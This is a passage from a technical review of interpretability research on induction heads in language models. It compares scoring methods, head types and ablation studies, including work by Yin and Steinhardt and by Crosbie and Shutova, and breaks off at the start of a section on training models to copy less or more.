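Yang and colleagues also computed the standard prefix-matching score, using a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens. Its correlation with the symbolic induction score across the heads of Llama-3.1 70B was only 0.11. They conclude that the two mechanisms use "disjoint sets of attention heads", which goes further than the evidence. The model has 5,120 heads, and a correlation this low is compatible with a few heads doing both. To rule that out, they would have to count the heads that rank near the top on both scores. But the result shows that a high prefix-matching score is almost useless for finding symbolic induction heads.

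The function vector score predicts the symbolic induction score much better, with a correlation of 0.86. To compute it, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer demonstrate the rule. They then insert a head's average output from intact prompts and measure how much this restores the probability of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two scores identify essentially the same heads, whose outputs can be thought of as function vectors.

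Some of this agreement comes from the method, because both scores measure the effect of replacing a head's output at the final position in ABA and ABB prompts. The heads involved also vary from task to task. When Yang and colleagues applied the mediation analysis to verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms, the heads' scores correlated much less between relations and with their scores on the other tasks, and some correlations were negative.

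Injecting function vectors is a more direct test. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traces the three stages in three model families. With no examples in the prompt, patching in activations from runs with examples raised accuracy from 1 to 56 percent. Injecting scaled function vectors raised it to as much as 86 percent and largely substituted for the induction stage. A companion paper, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, reports that patches from the induction stage also work between prompts that have no tokens in common. These results support the view that symbolic induction heads pass on a rule.

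### Linking related words

"Semantic induction head", the oldest of the three names, comes from *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024). In "a nice pen for writing", "nice" modifies "pen", and a pen is used for writing. Ren and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend to "pen" and raise the probability of "nice" or "writing". Here "pen" is the head of the relation, and "nice" or "writing" is its tail.

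The test applies to tokens that come after both words. At each one, the researchers check whether an attention head gives "pen" more than 2.2 times the attention it gives any other token. If so, they compute a relation index, which works much like the copying score but counts the increase for the tail instead of the attended word:

relation index = q(tail) / Σ q(all tokens so far)

q is how far the head raises a token's probability above the mean, or zero if it does not raise it. The researchers average the index over positions and pairs. As printed, the formula applies the OV circuit to the current token rather than the attended token. This is probably a slip, because an index computed that way would not measure the effect of attending to "pen".

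Ren and colleagues applied the test to InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, using 1,000 paragraphs with labelled relations. For the grammatical relations between subjects or objects and their verbs, the highest values were close to 0.3. As a baseline, they replaced the tail with the tenth token of the text, which gave values below 0.1. They also tested seven semantic relations, such as "part of" and "used for", and found 5 to 15 heads for each.

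The semantic test replaced each named entity with a capital letter, so a head could not rely on what the model learned about particular words. But the baseline is weak, because the two words of a relation are often close together, while the tenth token may be far from either. A head that promotes nearby words, or any other capital letter, could beat this baseline without representing a relation.

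The evidence that these heads contribute to in-context learning comes from when they develop. Ren and colleagues trained a 20-layer model and tested it throughout training. The model used its context to reduce its loss from the start, learned to give answers in the right format after about 400 steps, and began giving correct answers after 1,000 to 2,000 steps. The relation index of some heads rose as the correct answers emerged, and the researchers inferred that semantic induction heads play "a crucial role" in in-context learning.

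Many other things change in a model over the same period, and Ren and colleagues plotted heads they had picked because the index was rising. They did not remove the heads to see whether the model got worse, or report how much they overlap with heads that do prefix matching. The ablations in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* later supported the general idea that tasks involving meaning depend on heads that carry meaning. But those experiments selected heads in a different way, so they don't confirm that such tasks depend on the heads Ren and colleagues picked.

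### Analogy or common mechanism

| Kind of head | What it matches | What it copies or promotes | Would the random-token test find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | The current token with an identical earlier one | The token that came next | Yes |
| Concept | In the patching test, an identical stretch of preceding text | The meaning of the whole next word | Mostly not, though a few heads do both |
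| Symbolic | The same place in an earlier example | The role of the item there | Rarely |
| Semantic | No match required | A word related to the attended one | Not by its definition; overlap unknown |

Concept heads are the most similar to literal induction heads. In the patching test, they find where the same text occurred earlier and copy the next word instead of the next token. They may also share an origin with literal heads, since some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7B had high token copying scores earlier in training. This pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

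The textbook circuit can't fully explain where concept induction heads attend. To find "ane" at the end of "windowpane", a head needs information about what came before the whole word. A previous-token head records at "ane" only that the token before it was "p". Some other component, or a chain of several, must bring the earlier information to the end of the word.

Yang and colleagues tested whether symbolic heads use the same mechanism as literal induction heads. If they do, their queries and keys should represent the preceding symbol, but these might instead represent an item's place within its line. The ABA and ABB tasks cannot separate these possibilities, so the researchers used longer patterns (AABA, ABCB and ABCC). They compared how similar the heads' queries and keys were across positions with what each hypothesis predicted. The observed similarities correlated more strongly with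 place in the line (0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys) than with the preceding symbol (0.33 and 0.29).

A symbolic induction head seems to find the corresponding slot in an earlier example, without searching for a matching symbol and moving one step forward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the name is an analogy. They use "induction" for any prediction of the next token from transition probabilities in the context.

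Even the analogy to induction heads is loose for semantic heads. The current token doesn't have to resemble anything earlier in the text, and the head promotes a different word from the one it attends to, so it has neither of the two properties in Olsson and colleagues' definition. Ren and colleagues kept mainly the earlier work's method for measuring what a head promotes.

Extending the name "induction head" to a new kind of head can imply a testable claim about its mechanism. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", so that the model should answer "3+3" with 7. The proposed circuit includes previous-token heads, as literal induction does. Removing these heads from Gemma-2 9B tested whether the behavior depends on them, and it almost completely restored ordinary addition. This doesn't prove that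 they feed the later heads in the same way as in the textbook circuit.

The names also affect whether evidence about in-context learning counts as evidence for induction heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* treats symbolic induction heads as function vector heads under another name. Yin and Steinhardt argue that function vector heads, rather than induction heads, are mainly responsible for few-shot learning. In Yang and colleagues' terminology, some of those function vector heads would be induction heads.

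## High-scoring heads with other jobs, and context-using heads that score low

A head that scores well on repeated random tokens can copy when repetition is the only useful cue for predicting the next token, but the score doesn't show what the head does on ordinary English text.

### Copying as a fallback

Some interpretability researchers suspect that many high-scoring heads do more complicated work on ordinary text, and do induction on random tokens only because nothing else is useful there (the fallback hypothesis). The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found fits this hypothesis, since no one could tell from its score on random tokens that it matches an English sentence to its French translation.

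Alternatively, induction may also be these heads' main job on ordinary text. Both accounts predict the same score on random tokens but differ on real text. If induction is a head's main job, most of its strong attention should go to tokens that followed an earlier match, and removing the head should do most of its damage at those positions. If induction is a fallback, the head should often attend strongly where nothing matches, and when a match competes with another cue, such as a name's role in the sentence, the head should often follow the other cue.

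### Four heads and one sentence

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Four of them, numbered 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 by layer and head, are in the top tenth of the model's 144 heads for both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. All four therefore count as behavioural induction heads, but the study calls only 5.5 and 6.9 induction heads.

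Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", as induction heads should. But "went" would be a bad prediction here. Later heads instead use the output of 5.5 and 6.9, which indicates which name has been repeated, to steer the last heads in the circuit away from "John".

The researchers tested what information this output carries by patching in outputs from altered sentences, for these two heads and for the duplicate-token heads that work alongside them. When they altered the information about where the first "John" was, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by at least 88 percent of the drop they got from patching the later heads directly. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, it fell by less than 8 percent of that drop.

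Kissane and colleagues later found that the relevant position is whether the repeated name came before or after the "and" that joins the two names. They patched in the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 from sentences that had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 percent of its preference for the right name. It kept 43 percent when the patched outputs came from sentences that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and".

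This makes heads 5.5 and 6.9 look more ordinary. If the sentence begins "John and Mary", the token after the first "John" is "and", so a head that only does induction would pick up the information the later heads use. This can't be the whole explanation, because with the names in the other order that token is "went". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 do induction in this sentence, and the unusual part is how the rest of the model uses the result, so they are weak evidence for the fallback hypothesis.

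Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are better evidence. They are name movers, which attend from the final "to" to the name that has not been repeated, and copy it. In the example, an earlier "to" is followed by "the", so literal induction would put the attention on "the". Ten of the study's 15 sentence templates contain an earlier "to". Yet the circuit's three name movers put 59 percent of their attention on the right name on average. If they had done literal induction wherever possible, and the templates were about equally common, that average could not have been much above a third.

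So in this task the name movers follow a name's role in the sentence when a literal match points elsewhere, as the fallback hypothesis predicts. But the literal match here is a single "to", and most matches in a random-token test are long. If head 9.9 responds only to longer matches, as head 5.1 in the same model does, then the "to" was not a match it could have followed. A fairer test would make a longer repeated phrase compete with the name.

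Kissane and colleagues examined the features most closely tied to each head and described 5.5 and 6.9 simply as induction heads, but 9.9 as "Copying, usually names, with some induction". The high-scoring heads therefore include some that seem to specialise in induction and one that does it only as a secondary job. This is a problem for Doan and colleagues' argument that a high prefix-matching score is enough to identify an induction head. Restoring the copying score as a second criterion would not fix it, because 9.9 also scores well on copying.

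Another group in the same circuit, the two negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, lowers the logits of the names it attends to. On repeated random tokens, these heads also lower the logit of the correct next token. If such a head also attends to that token, a score based only on attention would label it an induction head, although it does the opposite of copying. The copying score would help identify this error.

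### Heads with several jobs

A head that performs several unrelated jobs is polysemantic. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes an example from a small model predicting argument names in a function's documentation. Head 1.4 acted as an induction head in one part of the prompt and attended to the last few tokens in another.

Researchers then examined this head's attention on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, which gave about five million attention patterns, one for each position. The most common behaviour they could identify was attention to the last few tokens. The second most common was inactivity, in which attention rests on special markers. They also found that the head sometimes attends from an indented new line to an earlier line break with a deeper indent. A large share of the patterns fitted none of their categories.

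To see whether the model relies on these behaviours, they wrote a set of prompts for each one and, at the position that mattered, forced the head to attend only to the start marker.

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Top prediction correct | Same, with attention redirected | Probability of the correct token | Same, with attention redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Finding a deeper indent | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
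| Attending to the last few tokens | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

The head was necessary for all three behaviours, and redirecting its attention at other positions made little difference. Because the prompts were designed to bring out each behaviour, the results don't show how much each one matters across ordinary text. Still, head 1.4 clearly performs induction as well as other functions.

GPT-2 Small's head 10.2 is a less certain case. Kissane and colleagues removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time and measured the loss on two tasks. In the first, the model copies a digit from earlier in the text, such as the "8" in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8". In the second, it predicts the random-looking characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/". Removing 10.2 increased the loss most on both tasks. The first task could be plain induction, since "8" followed the earlier "/", but plain induction can't explain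 the second if the address is new.

*Interpretability in the Wild* classes head 10.2 as a backup name mover, one of eight heads that take over when the regular name movers are removed. Neither study of this model singles it out as an induction head or states its prefix-matching score, so it isn't yet a good example of a high-scoring head with an unrelated job. Most name movers and backup name movers make the correct next token more likely on repeated random sequences, so 10.2 probably copies, but this is little evidence of where it attends.

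Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of GPT-2 Small's heads are polysemantic. They inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head, and all ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. The estimate could be too low, because a head might have another job that does not show up in those ten features. It could also be too high, because the count depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of head 5.10 track the context of a passage, but the annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated.

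Luger and colleagues found an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that has three distinct behaviours. It helps the model keep track of line width by attending from each line break to the one before. It also attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Its queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours. This is not an induction head, and the researchers picked it because its behaviours separated so cleanly. The example shows that a head in a commercial model can have unrelated jobs, but it doesn't show how often induction heads do.

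The other head was first noticed for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions. On a wider range of text, it also helped to label the sentiment of a passage and to follow a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that these are all one general job, though they had looked at only a handful of examples. Although the cases used different features, which suggests several jobs, the head's key weights mapped those features close together, and its output always copied something the model had marked as relevant.

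### Heads the random-token test misses

The test can also miss heads that use context. In a forum discussion of the fallback hypothesis, Arora asked whether some heads might do something like induction on real text but not respond to random tokens because these are so unlike the training data.

The reply gave unpublished evidence from GPT-2 Small. Researchers had replaced the distant context in a head's input with text from an unrelated document, one head at a time, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads that scored low on the induction test depended heavily on distant context.

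This was a forum comment with no list of heads or effect sizes. The commenter promised that the work would soon be public, but no published version seems to have appeared. The commenter also left open whether these heads do a kind of induction or use the context in some other way.

They could, for instance, be heads that supply induction heads with information, like the previous-token head in Qwen2.5-1.5B that helped an induction head choose between several matches. Saanum and colleagues also found a version that attends to several previous tokens, and suggest that a chain of such heads can pass information forward from far back. These heads' attention doesn't depend on an earlier match, so they should score close to zero on prefix matching. The comment didn't specify whether the head's outputs at the distant positions also changed, so it's unclear whether the GPT-2 experiment would have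 picked out heads like these.

*Interpretability in the Wild* provides evidence that a test on random tokens can miss an important head of a related kind. The paper used repeated random tokens to check its duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three highest-scoring heads in the model, but the test did not pick out head 0.10. On web text, 0.10 does attend to the earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name.

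Head 0.10 failed the random-token test but contributed more on this task than head 3.0, which passed. With all three heads removed from the circuit, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 0.60. Putting back only 3.0 raised the gap to 1.05, and putting back only 0.10 raised it to 1.66. Head 0.10 is not an induction head, because it attends to the earlier copy of the current token and not to the token after that copy. But the random-token test would just as easily miss an induction head that responded only to names.

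### Are most of them mainly induction heads?

One of the researchers who introduced induction heads argued in an online exchange that most heads identified as induction heads are at least primarily that. On this view, much of the contrary evidence only refines the description. Matching a longer prefix is still induction, and some general copying is unsurprising because induction heads were always supposed to be a special kind of copying head. The researcher accepted that they may also have minor jobs, but thought a strong main job is enough for tracing circuits because the minor ones would interfere little.

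The argument rested mainly on informal inspection of many random examples. The same researcher had also seen a contrary case, in which some components looked important for arithmetic in text consisting of sums. On the full range of training text, those components also did other things, often as their primary function.

The best direct evidence for the view covers two heads in GPT-2 Small, 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues took a random sample of the model's training text and kept the positions where either head gave at least 0.3 of its attention to some token other than the start marker. In most of these cases, 5.5 was attending to the token after a one-token match, and 5.1 to the token after a longer match, so induction accounts for most of their strong attention on real text. But both heads were already known as induction heads, and the check didn't include heads such as 9.9, which might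 well behave differently.

In a much larger survey, Oskin sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve kinds, over 102,400 positions in four novels. He excluded attention to "sinks", the tokens that receive a head's attention when it has nothing to contribute. Only 1.7 percent of the remaining attention went to the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Another 1.7 percent went to similar targets, where the match was between internal representations instead of tokens. Nearly every head mixed several kinds of attention, and the median head's most common kind accounted for just 23 percent.

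These figures are averages over all heads, though, and nobody claims that most heads are induction heads. For 981 of the 1,024, the leading kind was distant content words, the previous token, tokens 17 to 64 places back, or the current token. Induction could have been the leading kind for the other 43, which is more than the 31 that a top-3-percent rule would label. Oskin also counts only the latest occurrence as an induction target, so a head that copies from an earlier one can appear to read distant content. The survey would have to report random-token scores for the same heads to be relevant to the dispute.

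A study could settle whether induction is the main job of high-scoring heads by selecting heads on random tokens in several models and then testing them on ordinary text. It would measure how much of each head's attention, excluding sinks, goes to tokens that followed any earlier match. It would also compare how much the loss rises when researchers remove the head's output only at those positions with how much it rises when they remove it everywhere else. If the induction positions account for most of the total rise, induction is the head's main job.

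The second measurement matters because attention can be a poor guide to influence. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) examined four GPT-2 heads that appear to link verbs with their subjects. Redirecting all four to a distracting noun weakened but did not eliminate the model's preference for continuations that fit the true subject.

The study would also have to define a match in advance. If only identical tokens count, a head that matches rhymes or translations will seem to have a different job, but if any resemblance counts, almost any attention to earlier text could pass as induction. Some heads may be hard to classify even with a fixed definition. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that a head with no clear function may be polysemantic or may be one part of a circuit spread over several heads, in which case measuring it alone would not reveal its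 job.

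## How the rule for choosing heads changes an ablation result

Ablating a head removes everything it does. When researchers ablate heads chosen by their scores on repeated random tokens, the effect includes the loss of any other functions those heads have. The result applies to that particular set of heads, and choosing heads by a different rule can give a different result in the same model.

### Ten invented heads

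Suppose a model has ten attention heads and answers 80 percent of few-shot questions correctly. Four heads have high induction scores, and two of these (heads 2 and 4) also carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. For simplicity, assume that ablating several heads lowers accuracy by the sum of their individual losses. The last column shows how much accuracy the model would lose if a head stopped doing induction but kept doing everything else.

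| Head | Induction score | Points lost if removed | Points lost if only its induction stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 to 10 | below 0.05 | 1 each | 0 |

Removing the four highest-scoring heads lowers performance by 24 points, which makes induction look essential. A researcher who wants to keep the task information out of the result might leave heads 2 and 4 in place and instead remove heads 5 and 6, the next two in the ranking. Removing heads 1, 3, 5 and 6 lowers performance by only 4 points, which makes induction look almost irrelevant.

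Stopping induction everywhere would lower this model's score by 11 points, but neither ablation gives that figure. The drop from the first ablation includes the effect of losing task information, which is not induction. The second ablation leaves out the heads responsible for 9 of the 11 points and includes two heads whose induction contributes nothing to the score.

The baseline also depends on a rule for choosing heads. Ablating four heads drawn at random from all ten would lower performance by 12 points on average, compared with 4 points if the four were drawn only from the six low-scoring heads.

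### Sparing the shared heads

Yin and Steinhardt looked for this kind of overlap in their 12 models. In each model, they ranked every head by its induction score and by its function vector score, and took the top 2 percent of each ranking as the induction heads and function vector heads.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was both an induction head and a function vector head. In the other five, 5 to 15 percent of the induction heads were also function vector heads. The lack of overlap in the seven models is weaker evidence that the groups are separate than it seems, because four of the 12 models have at most 144 heads, so each group in those four contains only one to three heads. A single shared head there would be an overlap of at least a third. In a model with 1,024 heads, each group has about 20 heads, so an overlap of 5 to 15 percent is one to three heads.

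Induction scores and function vector scores are still related. In most models, the function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads were at about the same percentiles for function vectors. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical function vector head would rank somewhere between 50th and 100th for induction. That is too low for the top 2 percent, but an ablation that removes heads in order of induction score would reach it after removing about 5 to 10 percent of the heads.

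Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 percent of each model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to compute the function vector scores. In the plain version of the experiment, they took heads from the top of each ranking. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random ones. As they removed more heads, the two effects converged. The two sets of removed heads also overlapped more, so we would expect the effects to converge even if induction contributed nothing.

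In the second version, Yin and Steinhardt spared any induction head in the top 2 percent on the function vector score, and any function vector head in the top 2 percent on the induction score. They removed the next head in the ranking instead, so the number of removed heads stayed the same. Removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters now reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced it substantially, although the strongest induction heads remained in place. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that most of the harm from the plain ablation of induction heads came from removing heads that scored high on both measures.

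In the seven models without overlap, the two versions remove exactly the same induction heads until the ablation goes beyond 2 percent. Any difference between them must therefore come from heads further down the induction ranking, which are strong function vector heads with fairly high induction scores.

The result also depends on the outcome measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the shared heads reduced the token-loss difference more than doing the same with function vector heads, though the gap narrowed in larger models. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. But that model's function vector scores were very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to have function vector heads.

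### Blocking only the induction pattern

Crosbie and Shutova reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. They removed the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and compared this with removing random heads from the same layers. They did not compute function vector scores, so their experiment corresponds to the plain version.

Some of their tasks used patterns that the models were unlikely to have memorised. In one, the models had to label a sequence of four letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. In another, they had to distinguish a fruit followed by an animal from a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Without examples, the models did no better than chance.

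Crosbie and Shutova also ran a more precise test, attention knockout. They kept the head in place but prevented each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same category. For example, the head could not attend from "grape" to the animals that had followed earlier fruits, or from the final colon to the labels that had followed earlier colons. They set the blocked attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so the head could still attend elsewhere. In the letter tasks, they applied the block only to labels, line breaks and colons.

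| Model and task | Share of heads | Intact model | Heads removed | Pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 1% | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 3% | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 3% | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 1% | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |
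| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 3% | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |

All these accuracies are for prompts with ten examples. On repeated letters, blocking the pattern in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy about 82 percent as much as removing the heads did, whether the researchers targeted 1 or 3 percent of the heads. On word pairs, it lowered accuracy 57 percent as much.

Knockout tests the mechanism more directly than removing heads does. If head 2 in the invented model had an unrelated job that used other parts of the prompt, removing the head would stop that job, but blocking the pattern would not. Blocking the pattern has a large effect, which shows that much of these heads' contribution to the tasks comes through the positions that induction would select.

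Crosbie and Shutova's knockout result doesn't show that the heads are doing induction. The blocked positions include the labels of the worked examples, and a head that summarises the task would probably read those too. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that, among candidate function vector heads in three Pythia models, those that supported the right answer directed 34 to 52 percent of their attention from the end of the prompt to the examples' labels. If some of Crosbie and Shutova's heads carried task information, knockout would probably have disabled that function as well as induction.

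At the final colon, the knockout also removes every earlier label, right or wrong. Matching on the colon alone would select all of these labels equally, so the head (or something that feeds it) must use other information to prefer "Foo" to "Bar". The knockout shows that the labels matter, but not how the head chooses among them.

In InternLM2-20B, blocking the induction pattern in 3 percent of heads lowered the score on repeated letters by 26.9 points, while removing those heads lowered it by 15.6. Crosbie and Shutova take the larger drop as a sign that the heads depend on the pattern. This interpretation needs caution because softmax moves the blocked attention to other positions, so the head may output misleading information where an ablated head would output an average. Blocking the same number of other positions in the same heads would show how much damage the redirected attention causes,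 but their random baseline removes whole heads.

On ordinary language tasks, they measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When the task was to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the 1 percent of Llama-3-8B's heads with the highest prefix-matching scores cut this benefit by 63.8 percent, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 percent. On a sentiment task, removing the high-scoring heads cut the benefit by 113 percent, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. Not every task showed such a difference. They did not run the knockout experiment on these tasks.

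The two studies' ablation results are compatible. Both found that the plain ablation does more harm than removing random heads, but they differ in how much of that harm they attribute to induction. The question remains open because nobody has repeated Crosbie and Shutova's letter and word tasks while leaving the function vector heads intact.

A better test would use prompts with a different separator before each label, to block the induction pattern in the shared heads. Literal induction would then have no earlier match for the final separator, but a function vector head could still read the labels. If the shared heads mattered just as much on these prompts, literal matching at the final separator could not explain their importance.

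### How many heads, and compared with what

Even when researchers test only copying, the number of heads they remove can change the result. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five highest-scoring induction heads from each of several models. This reduced the models' gain from repetition by between 3.6 and 63.7 percent. Five heads are about 0.5 percent of the 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B but a much larger share of a small model, so removing five heads is not the same test in each.

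Xu tried three rules for choosing heads in Pythia-410M. The first selected six heads by a property of their weights, and removing them reduced accuracy on an induction task by 43 percent. The second also considered each head's second most prominent behaviour, and removing the heads it selected reduced accuracy by 77 percent. The third selected all 11 heads that attended to the induction target at least 50 times as much as a baseline, and removing those reduced accuracy to zero. The intact model got only 3.7 percent of the answers right, so even the drop to zero was a change of just 3.7 percentage points. One of the heads mainly attended to the first token, so a rule that gave each head a single job would not have called it an induction head, although removing it alone halved the model's accuracy.

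A small ablation can also have the opposite effect to a larger one. Doan and colleagues report that removing three induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B improved performance on letter-pattern tasks. Crosbie and Shutova had found that removing the top 1 percent of heads from Llama-3-8B, or about ten, reduced accuracy on similar tasks by 24 to 32 points with ten examples. The studies used different releases of the model and different ways of disabling heads, so the number of heads may not fully explain the difference.

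Other rules build in assumptions about where the heads are. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) selects the top 2 percent of heads within each layer by copying score. This rule selects heads even from the first layer, where the textbook circuit cannot exist.

The choice of control heads can make an effect look larger or smaller. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) excludes the 300 heads with the highest induction scores from its random sample. This keeps moderately strong induction heads out of the controls, but the control heads may also be less useful for everything else. Saanum and colleagues made a similar choice when they tested heads that carry information about the wider context. They removed heads from which a classifier could read this information with over 85 percent accuracy, and drew their controls only from heads at or below 55 percent. Leaving out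 the heads in between makes the contrast sharper than it would be if the controls came from all the remaining heads.

Sometimes no clean control exists. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* also tested a larger group of heads linked to induction. In Pythia-2.8B, this group contained 443 heads, including more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so a control with the same number of heads per layer had to include 222 heads from the group itself. Removing these control heads eliminated 90.5 percent of the gain from repetition.

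Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the single strongest induction head from each of eight small models and measured the effect on a synthetic copying task. In three models, this did clearly more harm than removing any of 24 random heads, but in the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not significant. Removing the whole MLP in the same layer did at least as much harm as removing the head. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

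This result doesn't make the MLP an induction component. An MLP in Pythia-70M has about 16 times as many parameters as one attention head and processes every token, so removing it disrupts much more. Harm alone is weak evidence about what a component does, because removing two very different components can do similar harm on the same task.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* found that ablating function vector heads reduced translation accuracy much as ablating concept heads did. Translation needs function vector heads to supply the output language and concept heads to supply the meaning, so the two kinds of head cannot be distinguished by the drop in accuracy alone.

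### Labels that change during training

An ablation's result also depends on when researchers score the heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function vector heads started with induction scores comparable to those of the dedicated induction heads, but these scores declined as their function vector scores rose. No eventual induction head had a high function vector score earlier in training.

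A researcher who labelled heads soon after step 1,000 would therefore put many future function vector heads in the induction group. Excluding the top 2 percent of heads by function vector score would not reliably prevent this, because those scores would still be low and might not identify the right heads. The same procedure at the end of training could put some of these heads in the function vector group instead.

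Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Some heads may do induction early in training and largely stop once they learn a more effective way to use examples, which lowers their induction scores. Alternatively, the heads may keep doing induction but also learn another function, so that their attention becomes more varied and their scores fall. If the second explanation is right, a function vector head at the end of training may still be an induction head that the random-token test no longer identifies well.

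They favour the first explanation because removing function vector heads without significant induction scores still does substantial harm. This result counts against the view that function vector heads depend on induction. However, "without significant induction scores" only means outside the top 2 percent, so a head at the 95th percentile would qualify. Such a head may do little induction in absolute terms, since most heads score close to zero, but the ablation cannot show that it does none. The first explanation also does not explain the function vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

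A rule that selects a fixed share of heads, such as the top 2 percent, can exclude a head even when its own behaviour has barely changed. Kapl and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that began with four layers and gained more by copying existing ones. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from two heads in the original four layers. One of those two still had a high prefix-matching score but had fallen out of the top 2 percent, while three of its copies took up places there.

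### Are the best induction heads excluded by fiat?

The obvious objection to Yin and Steinhardt's method is that it excludes the most capable induction heads from the induction group. A head with a high function vector score helps the model give right answers in few-shot prompts. If researchers leave such heads out of the ablation because they help, we should expect the remaining heads to help less. Scoring and testing on separate tasks reduces this problem, but heads that are useful for one set of tasks are likely to be useful for others.

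No published reply seems to develop this objection, and its strength depends on what "capable" means. If it means good at the random-token test, the objection mostly fails. The rule excludes from the ablation none of the top 2 percent of induction heads in seven models, and at most 15 percent of them in the rest. The ablation therefore still removes nearly all the strongest heads by that definition, with little effect on few-shot accuracy in the larger models.

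But "capable" could also mean able to match roles or meanings. That broader definition includes symbolic induction heads, which the rule would often leave out of the ablation because their outputs act much like function vectors. These are among the induction heads most likely to matter for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt's result is therefore good evidence about heads that score high on random tokens, but it cannot rule out that few-shot learning depends on more abstract kinds of induction.

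Sparing function vector heads may also leave heads that carry task information in the induction group. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, none of the heads that carried the "add one" rule were function vector heads. If an induction group included heads like these, ablating it would overstate the effect of induction. This matters more for studies that find a large effect than for Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, where the effect of ablating induction heads was close to that of ablating random heads.

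A small effect is also ambiguous, because heads within a group can work against each other. In one of Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, removing the heads that supported the right answer lowered its log-probability relative to the wrong one by 0.25. Removing the heads that suppressed the right answer raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it. Wang studied candidate function vector heads on artificial rules that the models could barely follow, so this does not show that the same thing happens among induction heads. But Yin and Steinhardt removed heads in groups, and a group result close to the random baseline could come from opposing effects that cancel out.

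Kapl and colleagues published the closest thing to a replication in October 2026. They repeated the ablation that spares shared heads on three models: an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, the model grown by copying layers, and one that runs some of its layers twice. All three were trained on the same data in the same order. Removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more in every model, and removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more, as Yin and Steinhardt had found.

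When larger shares of heads were removed, however, induction heads mattered more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, both for few-shot performance and for predicting later tokens. With 9 percent of heads removed, the damage from losing induction heads grew over the course of the text and eventually exceeded that from losing function vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one. How much a model relies on high-scoring induction heads therefore depends partly on how it is built and trained, even when the rule for choosing them stays the same.

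## Training models to copy less or more

Ablation shows what a trained model relies on, but a head could matter during training and become unnecessary later. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out with high induction scores, so models may have to learn literal induction before they can learn more abstract ways to use a prompt. Three groups have changed how much literal induction a model learns and measured what else changes.

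### Skipping predictable repeats

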